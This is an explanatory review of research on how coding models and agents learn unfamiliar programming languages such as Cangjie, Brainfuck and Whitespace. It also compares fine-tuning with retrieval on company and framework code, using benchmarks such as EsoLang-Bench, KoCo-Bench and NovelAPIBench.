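Shen and colleagues conclude that for a language with as little code as Cangjie, having a model learn during the task works better than fine-tuning. Their figures don't establish this, because the fine-tuned models were much smaller than the agents' models. The researchers trained one of them, the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, on existing Cangjie code and then on 1,200 programming problems. It solved 34.8% of the 155 exercises. The other two, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, came from earlier studies of translation into Cangjie.

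The trained models did well for their size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model solved about ten times as many exercises as DeepSeek-V3.2 did unaided, though DeepSeek-V3.2 is far larger and newer. The 7-billion-parameter translator got 61.2% of the Java functions right, more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with repeated retrieval (57.6%) and only three points behind DeepSeek-V3.2 as an agent. The translator's programs also compiled more often than those of any of the three agents.

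To separate the effect of the method from that of the model, researchers would have to test the same model fine-tuned on Cangjie, working as an agent, and with both methods combined. The study shows that a frontier model with a manual and a compiler can write short Cangjie programs fairly reliably without any training on the language. Claude Code's success on some KOCO-BENCH tasks is similar evidence.

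### Eighty simple problems in five strange languages

Cangjie looks much like other modern languages, so a model can carry over a lot of what it knows. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, chose languages where this is much harder. Esoteric languages are programming languages that people invent as jokes, puzzles or experiments. The benchmark uses five:

- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents.
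- Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a grid, and the program can run through it in any direction.
- Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda builds every program by combining a few basic functions.
- Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play.

Brainfuck and Shakespeare can each express any computation that Python can. In May 2026, Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 GitHub projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare.

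The benchmark has 80 problems, 20 at each of four levels of difficulty. The easiest include adding two integers, and the hardest include finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program had to produce exactly the right output on six tests. The best models solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, so any failures they had in the other languages were due to the language rather than the difficulty of the problem.

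The prompt contained about 80 to 140 lines of documentation for the language. One of the researchers solved most of the problems using only this documentation and an interpreter, a program that runs code directly. The documentation was therefore enough for a person who could experiment.

With the documentation alone, GPT-5.4 solved 2.5% of the problems (two of the 80) in each of Brainfuck, Befunge-98 and Shakespeare, and none in the other two languages. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points across all models and languages. Sharma and Chopra then let the models learn by trying. After each attempt, the model received the input, expected output and actual output for all six tests, along with any errors, and could revise its program up to five times. The best result was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98. No model solved a problem above the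 easiest level in any of the five languages.

The models' results look like strong evidence against the view that a model needs only a manual and a compiler, since they had a manual, five rounds of feedback and even the answers to the tests. In March 2026, the project page for *EsoLang-Bench* concluded that models write code from memorised training data rather than by genuine reasoning. It also reported an early test of agents, in which Codex reached only 13.8% on Brainfuck, about twice what prompting alone achieved.

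### The same problems with files and a shell

Three months later, Sharma and Chopra published a follow-up with Sushrut Thorat, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They tested six agents on the same 80 problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent had its own folder, a shell, and about a page of reference notes on the language. It could run its code any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem. After each submission, it saw how its program had done on six hidden tests, but not the tests themselves. The agent worked through all 80 problems in one session, so it could reuse anything it had written for earlier ones.

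| Agent's model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

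The results were stable across three runs of each combination of agent and language, with the number of problems solved varying by at most two. The figure for Kimi K2.5 is less certain than the others because the paper's settings list an older model, Kimi K2 Thinking, instead.

GPT-5.4 went from zero to 100% on Whitespace, which the March project page had described as completely unsolved. The earlier scores therefore measured what the model could do in a few attempts without tools, not what it could learn about the language. Some of its knowledge may still have come from training. Brainfuck is well known among programmers, and Sharma, Thorat and Chopra point out that they cannot inspect the closed models' training data. Even so, the model evidently could not use any such knowledge until it could write files and run them.

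The six agents' scores also span 88 points on the esoteric languages, but lie within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in popular Python projects. An agent that nearly matches the best one in Python may therefore be much worse in a language it has to work out for itself.

### Programs that write the program

The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs that printed the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. The researchers call this approach metaprogramming.

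Brainfuck shows why learning by trying helps. A program has a pointer that starts at memory cell 0, `>` and `<` move it, and `+` and `-` change the cell it is on. A pair of brackets repeats the commands inside it until the current cell is zero. To add the number in cell 0 to the number in cell 3, a programmer writes `[->>>+<<<]`, which takes one from cell 0, moves three cells right, adds one, moves back and repeats. A programmer writing this by hand has to remember which cell holds what and where the pointer is. If the second number moves to cell 4, they have to change every such line.

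A short Python function can do this counting:

```python
def add_into(src, dst):
    step = dst - src
    return "[-" + ">" * step + "+" + "<" * step + "]"
```

Calling `add_into(0, 3)` returns the line above, and `add_into(0, 4)` returns the version for the other cell. With a few dozen functions like this, the agent can plan a program in terms of named cells and have Python generate the symbols.

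Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs, all short, by hand. The fourth problem was to add two integers, which is hard in Brainfuck because a cell holds only the numbers 0 to 255 and input arrives one character at a time. The agent first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python library that tracked the pointer, assigned each cell a purpose, and stored a number as separate decimal digits with a cell for the sign. The library produced a 24,500-character Brainfuck program that passed. The agent reused the library for multiplication and many later problems. GPT-5.4 built a similar library.

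To test how much generators helped, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra told the two strongest agents to write the target language directly and blocked them from running generators. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 problems solved to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. The generator's language mattered much less. Opus 4.6 solved 64 problems with Python, 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, and GPT-5.4 solved 77 to 79 with each.

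The ban may exaggerate the effect of generators, because the researchers enforced it by taking away the agents' shell. An agent with a shell can also write scripts that test a program on many inputs, and losing those would lower its score too. Putting the two studies together shows how GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score changed as it gained more ways to experiment:

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Brainfuck problems solved |
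|---|---|
| Read the documentation | 2.5% |
| Revise up to five times after seeing test results | 6.2% |
| Work as an agent, without generators or a shell | 36.3% |
| Work as an agent, with both | 98.8% |

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra say on the project page that agents solve Whitespace without generators and that the ban hardly affected it. But an appendix to the paper describes an 84-line generator that Opus 4.6 built before the first Whitespace problem and used from then on. The appendix also notes that ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt programs made of invisible characters. Generators may therefore have been just as important for Whitespace.

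For Shiftbook, an agent could write a Python library that generates files in the company's scheduling language, and check the output with the company's own tools. But generated code can be hard to maintain. A Brainfuck program of 24,500 characters, for example, would be impractical to correct by hand. The company would therefore have to keep the Python library and treat it as the source code. A chip designer whose colleagues review every line of Verilog might not accept that.

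### Passing the method on to weaker agents

If the strong agents succeed because they think of writing a generator, telling weaker agents to do so should help. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tried this in two forms. The first was a page or two of written advice, based on Opus 4.6's successful session, to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits, test on many inputs, and correct the generator instead of the Brainfuck it produced. The second added working Python code, with functions for Brainfuck and a simulator for Befunge-98, but no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

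| Agent's model and language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice made almost no difference, but with the code, Sonnet 4.6 solved as many Brainfuck problems as Opus 4.6 had solved without help. The middle agents evidently understood what to do but could not build the tools to do it. According to the paper, they typically failed by writing a generator that produced faulty code or by starting to patch the output by hand. Haiku 4.5 could not use the tools even when it had them.

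A skill file that only describes a difficult procedure may not help a weaker agent, whereas one that includes tested scripts may help a great deal. The haulage company could pay for a strong agent to build a library of such scripts once and let a cheaper agent use it afterwards. Brainfuck is an extreme case, however, because the method is much harder to carry out than to describe. When the advice is a single fact, such as the flood-frequency distribution in SkillsBench, it can be enough without scripts.

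Extra attempts were not enough to make the weak agents succeed either, since an agent gains little from more error messages if it cannot interpret them. Agents were tested with limits of 3, 5, 15 or 30 code runs per problem, and with no limit. Opus 4.6 solved more problems in both languages as the limit rose. Sonnet 4.6 improved on Befunge-98 but not on Brainfuck, and Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom whatever the limit.

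This is a serious limitation for a company that keeps its code on its own machines and so has to use a small model. Shen and colleagues tested their agent only with frontier models, so the Cangjie results don't show whether a 7-billion-parameter model could learn the language this way. Training may be the more realistic choice for such a company.

### What the attempts cost

An agent that learns by trying uses many tokens because the model processes the whole session so far at each turn, so the total grows faster than the number of turns. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model starts the fifteenth turn with 28,000 tokens to read, and over the session it reads 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 14) = 210,000. Model providers often charge less for text that the model has recently processed, but an agent's answer still costs much more than one produced in a single turn. Shen and colleagues set their limit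 of 15 turns partly to contain this cost.

Agents that keep nothing between tasks also use tokens relearning the same things. The Cangjie agent started each exercise afresh, so it had to rediscover what it had already learned about imports. The agents in the esoteric languages kept their files, and later problems took fewer tokens once they had a working library. Opus 4.6 solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half the output tokens that Sonnet 4.6 used, so a more capable model can cost less overall, depending on its price per token. An agent working on a single company's code can also save its discoveries as notes, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for business databases.

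In a 2026 blog post, the programmer Dan Luu measured the cost and correctness of programs that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in many programming languages. One task was to write a complete decoder for zstd, a widely used compression format, from its official specification. The other was to write a version of the document converter Pandoc. On both tasks, programs in more obscure languages tended to be less correct and cost more to write. Luu warns that two tasks are too few to judge any one language, and the link with a language's popularity was only weak to moderate on the decoder. The results suggest that an agent's ability to experiment reduces the disadvantage of a rare language but doesn't remove it.

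Luu also noticed agents repeating the same small mistake. Codex often ran Rust's build tool with the wrong arguments, read the error and corrected itself, which took a noticeable amount of time on real projects. A short instruction in the prompt prevented this. Learning by trying works well alongside written instructions here, because one line in the prompt can save an agent from rediscovering the same fact.

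### Slow checkers and errors that stay hidden

Both sets of experiments had ideal conditions for trial and error. The Cangjie exercises and the esoteric-language problems are small programs that an agent can rerun quickly and at almost no cost. Repeated attempts are harder in many specialised fields. If a simulation takes an hour, 15 attempts take nearly two working days. Commercial chip-design tools need licences, and a program for a quantum computer may have to wait for a machine. Even among the esoteric languages, the researchers dropped Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

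An agent that tries out `reserve` on the haulage company's live system will also move a real driver to a different shift. To let the agent experiment safely, the company would need a test copy of Shiftbook with invented drivers, which someone would have to build and maintain.

How well agents learn by trying also depends on the programming language. The Cangjie compiler checks types before a program runs, so it catches many mistakes that Python would reveal only when it reached the faulty line, or not at all. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other languages. Ronacher argues that agents also struggle in languages that let programmers leave types out of the code, because the agent then has to get them from a compiler error or a separate tool. A library with explicit types and clear error messages should be easier to learn by trying.

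The greatest difficulty is code that runs but gives wrong results. In Luu's decoder task, the agents did not have the tests, and 36 of the 40 Clojure programs they wrote at a medium effort setting failed tests because they used a conversion that works for byte values up to 127 but fails from 128 to 255. An agent that never tried a large value saw no error. At the highest effort setting, only 5 of 40 programs failed this way. Clojure did much better on the Pandoc task, where the agents could see some of the tests, and Luu gives this bug as a major reason for the difference.

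The tests in the other experiments also gave the agents information that a developer might not have. Opus 4.6 began its Brainfuck library after a failed submission, and without tests it might have given a user the 1,884-character program. The Cangjie agent could check its work with `Submit`. An agent in a real project has to write its own tests, and it can only test for requirements it knows about. The agents in DVBench could run simulations but still missed bugs because they did not think of the right inputs.

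Cipollone and colleagues object that an agent looks up only what it recognises it does not know. Their objection therefore still applies to mistakes that produce no error, such as forgetting the noticeboard.

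## Fine-tuning and retrieval compared on the same tasks

Further pre-training beat a manual in the prompt for Gleam and MoonBit. For Cangjie, agents with the documentation beat fine-tuned models, although the fine-tuned models were far smaller. A fairer test gives one model the same material through fine-tuning and through retrieval, and scores it on the same tasks. Several groups have run something close to this, and their results differ on which method works better.

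### One small model and eleven frameworks

Jiang and colleagues designed KoCo-Bench, released in January 2026, to compare fine-tuning and retrieval on the same tasks. Most coding benchmarks contain only tasks, but KoCo-Bench also includes the documentation, source code and usage examples of 11 software frameworks for models to learn from, about 77,000 lines per framework. The tasks come from 25 projects built on some of those frameworks. A model has to write 131 of the projects' functions from descriptions, and each function has 8.6 tests on average. For robotics and the Ascend family of AI processors, the benchmark uses 107 multiple-choice questions instead of projects.

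They tried four ways of getting the material into Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, whose training data ends in February 2024, before developers had released most of the frameworks:

- further pre-training of all the weights on the raw files (Jiang and colleagues call this supervised fine-tuning);
- the same training with LoRA;
- BM25 retrieval, with the function's name and parameters as the query and the five best matches in the prompt;
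- kNN-LM, which looks up similar passages every time the model chooses a token.

Later experiments also included embedding retrieval and true supervised fine-tuning, for which Gemini 3 Flash wrote a request to go with each function in the frameworks' code.

| Method | Functions solved | Tests passed | Solved in at least one of ten attempts | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 7.5% | 15.5% | 8.4% | 19.6% |
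| Further pre-training | 6.5% | 13.4% | 11.7% | 29.7% |
| Further pre-training with LoRA | 6.5% | 13.0% | 10.2% | 26.7% |
| BM25 retrieval | 7.4% | 18.9% | 14.5% | 30.3% |
| kNN-LM | 6.0% | 13.3% | 7.9% | 25.4% |
| Embedding retrieval | 8.8% | 18.9% | not reported | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 19.4% | not reported | not reported |

The pass rates in the first column are all within three points of each other, which is too close to rank the methods. Each rate is an average over four fields with equal weight, and one of those fields, model optimisation, seems to have only 18 functions, since its scores are multiples of 1/18. Passing one more or one fewer function in that field changes the average by 1.4 points.

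The comparison was also slightly uneven, because retrieval could search the rest of the function's project, while the trained models had seen only the framework. Training was further disadvantaged because Jiang and colleagues trained an instruct model on raw files, which can damage its ability to follow requests. That may be why the model trained on requests and answers did slightly better than the ones trained on raw files.

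### A look-up at every token

kNN-LM is the least familiar of the four methods. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced it as a way to give a language model new text without training it. The model reads the text once. At each position, the system stores a vector that represents everything before that point, together with the token that came next. When the model later writes something, the system finds the stored vectors closest to its current position and checks which tokens followed them. Closer neighbours count for more:

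p_kNN(y) = (sum of exp(−d) over neighbours followed by y) ÷ (sum of exp(−d) over all neighbours)

Here d is the distance to a neighbour. The system then mixes this with the model's own prediction:

p(y) = λ · p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y)

Suppose a model has just written `shiftbook.` and gives `assign` a probability of 0.50 and `reserve` 0.05. The haulage company's stored code contains three close neighbours of this context, two at distance 1 followed by `reserve` and one at distance 2 followed by `cancel`. The neighbours give `reserve` a probability of 0.84. With λ = 0.65, the final probability of `reserve` is 0.65 × 0.84 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.56, and that of `assign` falls to 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.18.

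Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.8 on a collection of books. Adding a store of similar books cut this to 20.5, and a model trained on the books reached 11.9. Within Wikipedia, retrieval did better than training. A model trained on 100 million tokens and given a store of three billion scored 13.7, while the same design trained on all three billion scored 15.2. The best λ was 0.25 on familiar text and 0.65 on a new domain. Jiang and colleagues used the default settings, so tuning might have helped on KoCo-Bench. But the method only improves the choice of the next token, and most of what makes a 52-line function correct is not visible from the few lines before each token.

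### Better answers to questions, no better code

Every method raised the score on the questions by six to eleven points but hardly changed the pass rate on code. The model may have learned the facts without being able to use them. But the questions and the functions come from different fields, so it might simply have learned the robotics and Ascend material better.

Even if the model had learned all the frameworks equally well, its code scores would have risen much less than its quiz scores. It only has to recognise one fact to answer a quiz question, but it needs several to write a function, and one mistake makes the function fail. Suppose a model gets each fact right 20% of the time and a function depends on three of them. If the facts were independent, it would get all three right 0.8% of the time, and raising the rate for each fact to 30% would raise this to only 2.7%. Real facts are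 not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

The errors fit this explanation. Invented functions and wrong arguments were the most common, followed by code that broke the framework's rules about data. In one case, the model had to compute a penalty using a controller object and called methods the object doesn't have, such as `compute_kl_divergence`. In another, it combined scores for each token of an answer with a score for the whole answer, and the program crashed because their shapes differed. A search for the object's name could prevent the first error. The second depends on a convention about two pieces of data, which a search on a function's name and parameters is less likely to find.

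### More material and a second framework

In KoCo-Bench, both kinds of raw-file training did worse on frameworks with more material to learn, while retrieval's scores had no clear relation to the amount of material. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a limit of training. But the larger frameworks may also be harder to use, and only training the model on different amounts of material from one framework would separate these two explanations.

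They also trained the model on two frameworks in turn and tested it on the first. It solved 7.1% of the functions when both frameworks came from the same field and 3.6% when they came from different fields. Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts overwrite old ones of a similar kind, which would predict more damage within a field than across fields. The two results may not conflict, because 7.1% and 3.6% match solving two and one out of 28 functions, so the difference could be a single function.

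### What the agent added

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 6.1% of the functions alone and 34.2% inside Claude Code, where it could read the frameworks and the project, run code and take up to 30 turns. Since the model was the same, the gain came from what the agent could read and do. Two open-source harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands, reached 18.5% and 17.5% with the same model. With Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, they scored 4.5% and 3.6%, slightly below the model's 5.2% without tools.

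Claude Code's 62.5% on retrieval systems, a field that seems to have only eight functions, slightly inflates its average, contributing 15.6 of the 34.2 points. The agent also used about 620,000 tokens per function, compared with 1,760 for the model alone. Jiang and colleagues did not give Claude Sonnet 4.5 the retrieved passages without the agent, so the experiment cannot show whether reading or running code mattered more.

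### A workflow language at Microsoft

An earlier comparison ended in a near tie. Bassamzadeh and Methani (2024), in *A Comparative Study of DSL Code Generation*, studied a Microsoft language for automating office work, in which a short program might post a message to a chat channel whenever somebody fills in a form. Between them, the programs call about 700 functions. The researchers collected 67,000 real programs and had GPT-4 write a matching request for each. They fine-tuned Codex, an early OpenAI code model, on these pairs with LoRA. For retrieval, they gave GPT-4 the 20 most relevant pairs and the definitions of the functions that appeared in them.

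Each of the 1,000 test programs received a similarity score, which was the number of function calls that matched the correct program, in order, divided by the number of calls in the longer program. If the correct program has two calls and the model writes both with an extra one between them, the score is 2/3. A program that did not parse or that called an invented function scored zero.

The average similarity was the same for both methods. Programs that did not parse were 5.3 points rarer with retrieval, but invented function names were 1.7 points more common and invented parameters 1.1 points more common. Fine-tuning evidently taught the names well, and the examples in the prompt taught the syntax at least as well as fine-tuning did. However, retrieval was used with GPT-4, a much stronger model than the fine-tuned Codex, so the tie in similarity does not show that the methods were equal.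 The evaluation also did not include running the programs.

### Completing lines of company code

In the largest comparison, *RAG or Fine-tuning?* (2025), Wang, Gao and colleagues tested both methods with the same models and the same code. They worked with the Tencent department that runs the messaging service WeChat, and used 120,000 of its C++ files both as training data and as the store to search. Six models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters were given 20 lines from other files in the same code base and had to predict the next line. The table shows how often the prediction matched the real line exactly, averaged over the six models.

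| Help given | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| None | 24.8% |
| Embedding retrieval, weakest of four models | 24.2% |
| Definitions of the functions called in the 20 lines | 27.0% |
| Further pre-training | 44.2% |
| Embedding retrieval, strongest of four models | 49.2% |
| BM25 retrieval | 53.8% |
| Further pre-training and BM25 retrieval | 57.4% |

BM25 retrieval beat training by almost ten points, but retrieval with the weakest embedding model was no better than picking code at random. A company that chose a poor search method would have concluded that training was far better than retrieval.

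An IBM team reached the opposite conclusion. *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* used two private code bases, a database system with 13 million lines of C and C++ and a Java platform with 1.3 million lines. The task was to complete a whole unit of code, such as the arguments of a function call or the body of a loop, without any instruction from the developer. The score was the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's output into the right answer. On function calls in the database code, the 8-billion-parameter Granite model's edit distance was 9,834 with neither method, 9,560 with retrieval and 45 after fine-tuning.

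Most of that gap has little to do with knowledge of the code, because the untrained model kept writing long after the call was complete. Each fine-tuning example ended with a stop marker, so the trained model learned to keep its output short. A second measure ignores the surplus text by using only the best-matching opening part of each output. On that measure, the distance was 84 without help, 82 with retrieval and 42 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore still halved the distance on function calls, but on the bodies of `if` statements it was worse than no help, at 229 against 188.

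### Scikit-learn and OpenCV

*Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation* (2026) used the smallest models of all, with about a billion parameters each. Freire, Andaló and Detlefsen had GPT-4o write roughly 20,000 exercises with solutions for each of three subjects, including the machine-learning library Scikit-learn and the image-processing library OpenCV. They either fine-tuned each model on the exercises with LoRA or retrieved three exercises and put them in the prompt. They scored the results with tests from an existing benchmark, and measured how similar the models' answers to held-out exercises were to GPT-4o's solutions. The table shows the results for Scikit-learn.

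| Model and method | Tasks solved | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 1B, no help | 13.2% | 62.8 |
| StarCoder 1B, retrieval | 4.6% | 74.5 |
| StarCoder 1B, fine-tuning | 20.4% | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, no help | 32.9% | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, retrieval | 29.6% | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, fine-tuning | 33.9% | 81.9 |

Fine-tuning did better in both columns, though DeepSeek-Coder gained only one point on the tests. The paper also reports a 30-point gain on OpenCV, from 20% to 50%, but there were only ten OpenCV tasks, so the gain is three more tasks solved.

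### Why the answers differ

The overlap between the test code and the stored code probably explains most of the disagreement about retrieval. Retrieval gained 29 points at Tencent, little at IBM once the surplus text is ignored, and almost nothing on KoCo-Bench. At Tencent, Wang, Gao and colleagues removed duplicate files, but a line from a test file could still appear word for word in another file, where BM25 could find it and the model could copy it. The IBM team checked that its training data did not contain the right answers. It also left out every file that a test came from, after finding that scores were otherwise much better than developers' experience with new code. In KoCo-Bench, the tests come from different projects than the frameworks, so there is even less to copy.

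The Tencent result is still useful because developers in a large company write many lines that closely resemble existing ones, and a tool that finds those lines helps them. It is weaker evidence about helping someone start a new kind of program.

The outcome also depends on what the search returns. *NovelAPIBench* tested Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B on 1,670 tasks that the model had failed three times without help. Each task required a Python function that library developers had added or changed since the end of 2023. The model solved 43.0% of the tasks when given only the function's signature, 67.2% with usage examples, but only 3.2% with a prose description of how the function works. A comparison that retrieves reference pages will therefore tend to favour training, especially if the training uses examples. That may be partly why the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on worked examples usually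 beat untrained ones given only specifications. At Tencent, where the search returned working code, retrieval beat training.

Predicting the next line also differs from writing a function. The next line depends mostly on local habits, such as variable names or which call usually comes next, and similar code shows these directly. When Jiang and colleagues tried a variant of kNN-LM built for code completion, the model solved 1.8% of their functions, compared with 7.5% without it.

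Generated code can become more similar to a reference answer while working less often. When StarCoder had retrieved exercises in its prompt, its Scikit-learn answers became much more like GPT-4o's, but the share of test tasks it solved fell by almost two-thirds. Freire and colleagues suggest that the examples led it to add unnecessary operations. The Microsoft and Tencent studies both measured closeness to a reference program, so neither shows how often the code worked.

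Testing on small models may also make retrieval look worse than it would on large ones. A model has to read the passages, decide which one applies and fit it into its code, and a billion-parameter model is poor at all of this. In *NovelAPIBench*, larger Qwen models solved more tasks when given the same information. None of the studies that tried both methods on the same model went above 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the models most developers now use.

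### Keeping up with a changing interface

When a library changes, a company that uses retrieval has to correct its documents and rebuild the index. At Tencent, the BM25 index of more than 900,000 functions and classes took two minutes to build, and the embedding indexes took one to two hours.

A company that uses training has to correct its examples and train the model again. Training took Wang, Gao and colleagues 23 hours on eight GPUs for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 41 hours for a similar DeepSeek model. The company should also check whether training has made the model worse at other tasks, because their trained models' average score on HumanEval fell from 44.7% to 34.0%, a much larger loss than Zhang and colleagues found after training on private libraries. Updating kNN-LM takes less work than training but more than retrieval. The model only needs to read the new code once,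 but the stored vectors work only with the model that produced them, so a company that changes models has to compute them all again.

Retrieval also works better for functions that did not exist when the model was trained. Bassamzadeh and Methani call this its main advantage for Microsoft's language, but left testing it to later work. For a function that has changed, the documentation should state the new signature clearly. In *NovelAPIBench*, adding signatures to examples raised the pass rate on changed functions from 61.2% to 71.4%, probably because a few examples may not show what has changed. It made almost no difference for entirely new functions.

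Retrieval, however, adds computation each time a developer uses it. With five retrieved passages, the average prompt at Tencent grew from 246 tokens to about 2,500, and the server processed text 78% more slowly. The search itself took only 11 milliseconds with BM25. A fine-tuned model needs neither the search nor the longer prompt. This matters in code completion, where IBM's developers disliked waiting more than a couple of seconds.

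Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 186 GPU-hours, which would cost about $370 at an assumed $2 an hour. If input tokens cost $0.10 per million, the extra 2,250 tokens in each prompt cost about $0.0002, so by this rough calculation training pays for itself after about 1.6 million completions. A company with 500 developers who each trigger 200 completions a day would reach that number in under three weeks. The haulage company, with a handful of developers, would take years, and Shiftbook would have changed long before then. The calculation leaves out the engineers' time, which may well cost more than the GPUs.

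### Training a model to use what it retrieves

A company can combine fine-tuning with retrieval, and the evidence for doing so is more consistent than the evidence for either method alone. At Tencent, fine-tuning added 3.7 points when used with BM25 retrieval. It added more where the search was weaker, including 10.4 points with one of the embedding models, so it made up for some of the search's failures.

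The two methods can also divide the work. Training can teach a model how to use documentation, while retrieval supplies the details that change. Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, or RAFT, is designed for this. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, each training example contains a question, the document that answers it and several documents that do not. The model learns to write out its reasoning, quoting the right document, and then to give the answer. The loss for one example is

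loss = −log p(reasoning and answer | question, right document, wrong documents)

For Shiftbook, an example might pair a request to move a driver with the relevant page, on `reserve`, and with irrelevant pages on cancelling shifts, printing rotas and booking holidays. The model has to find the relevant page and ignore the rest, a skill weaker models lack when a search returns five plausible functions.

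*NovelAPIBench* tested this division directly by training Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B on tasks for some functions and then giving it 348 tasks for functions it had never seen. The table shows the share it solved.

| Training | Without information about the function | With full information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 71.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| RAFT | 1.7% | 85.3% |

The models had not trained on the functions in the test, so the low scores in the middle column do not show that training cannot teach a function. The right-hand column shows that they learned something more general about using a description. Even when given the full information, the model ignored the function and wrote its own version in 6.9% of the tasks before training and 0.3% afterwards. Wu and colleagues got a similar result using reinforcement learning with descriptions of changed interfaces.

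For these scores, the model was given only the right information, picked by hand. When the untrained model had to rely on a search instead, its pass rate fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. Even when the search found the right function, the model scored 6.4 points lower than with hand-picked information. RAFT trains a model to ignore irrelevant documents, so it might recover some of that loss, but the researchers report the trained models' results only with hand-picked information.

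### An experiment that would settle the question

The existing comparisons don't test a strong current model with both fine-tuning and retrieval done well, which is the case that matters most to a company choosing now. A decisive experiment would start with a large open-weight model whose developer has published both the base and instruct versions, because the best results for Gleam and MoonBit needed both. Every version of the model would get the same collection of documentation, source code and examples.

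Training would include further pre-training on the raw files, a step to restore the model's ability to follow instructions, and fine-tuning on generated examples. Retrieval would use the best of several search methods, chosen on separate practice tasks, with the same tuning budget as training. The researchers would also test a model with both training and retrieval, and give hand-picked passages to the model without this extra training to measure how much a better search method could help. They would run each version as an agent that can compile and test its code, because Claude Code's result suggests that this ability could matter more than either training or retrieval.

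The test projects should be new and share no code with the collection, and the tests should stay hidden from the agent. The study should also use many more tasks than KoCo-Bench. With 131 functions and pass rates near 35%, two separate sets of results can differ by about 11 points by chance. Reliably detecting a real difference of five points would take about 1,500 tasks, or fewer if researchers compare the methods task by task.

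Halfway through the experiment, the researchers could rename some of the library's functions and record how long each method takes to recover its score and how much the recovery costs. Closed models would be harder to include because outsiders cannot freely change their weights. A company that wants to use a closed model would learn only from the retrieval half of the experiment.

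## Whether the missing thing is knowledge, context or skill

Training and retrieval both supply information, so the choice between them matters only if models fail for lack of information. Researchers disagree about whether they do. Suppose an agent at the haulage company writes a function that moves a driver to another shift, but payroll keeps paying for the old one. The agent may have lacked knowledge, if nothing it could read mentioned the noticeboard. The problem may have been context, if other code in the project posted to the noticeboard but the agent never opened that code or overlooked the line. Or the agent may have lacked engineering skill, if it knew the rule but posted the change before checking that the reservation had gone through.

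The right remedy depends on the cause. If nobody has written the rules down, the company's developers should do so. If the agent reads too little, the company needs a better harness or search tool. If the agent engineers badly, more documents won't help, and the company would do better to pay for a stronger model or more careful review.

### Handing over everything the answer needs

The usual test is to give a model all the information a correct answer depends on and see which tasks it still fails. Zhang and colleagues supplied the specifications of private libraries, and CodeRAG-Bench supplied the files that the developers changed to fix the bug. Scores rose in both experiments, but Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o still failed most of those tasks.

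A model that still fails when given "everything" does not always lack skill. "Everything" usually means the code or documentation that the answer calls, which leaves out rules found elsewhere in the project. Some failures are also just formatting errors. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) gave models the files that the correct fix changes, and in early trials seven of the nine patches they wrote could not be applied to the code. The researchers switched to a program that builds the patch from the model's search-and-replace edits. Otherwise, formatting errors would have looked like bad engineering. Giving a model these files can also overstate its skill, because the choice of files tells it where to work.

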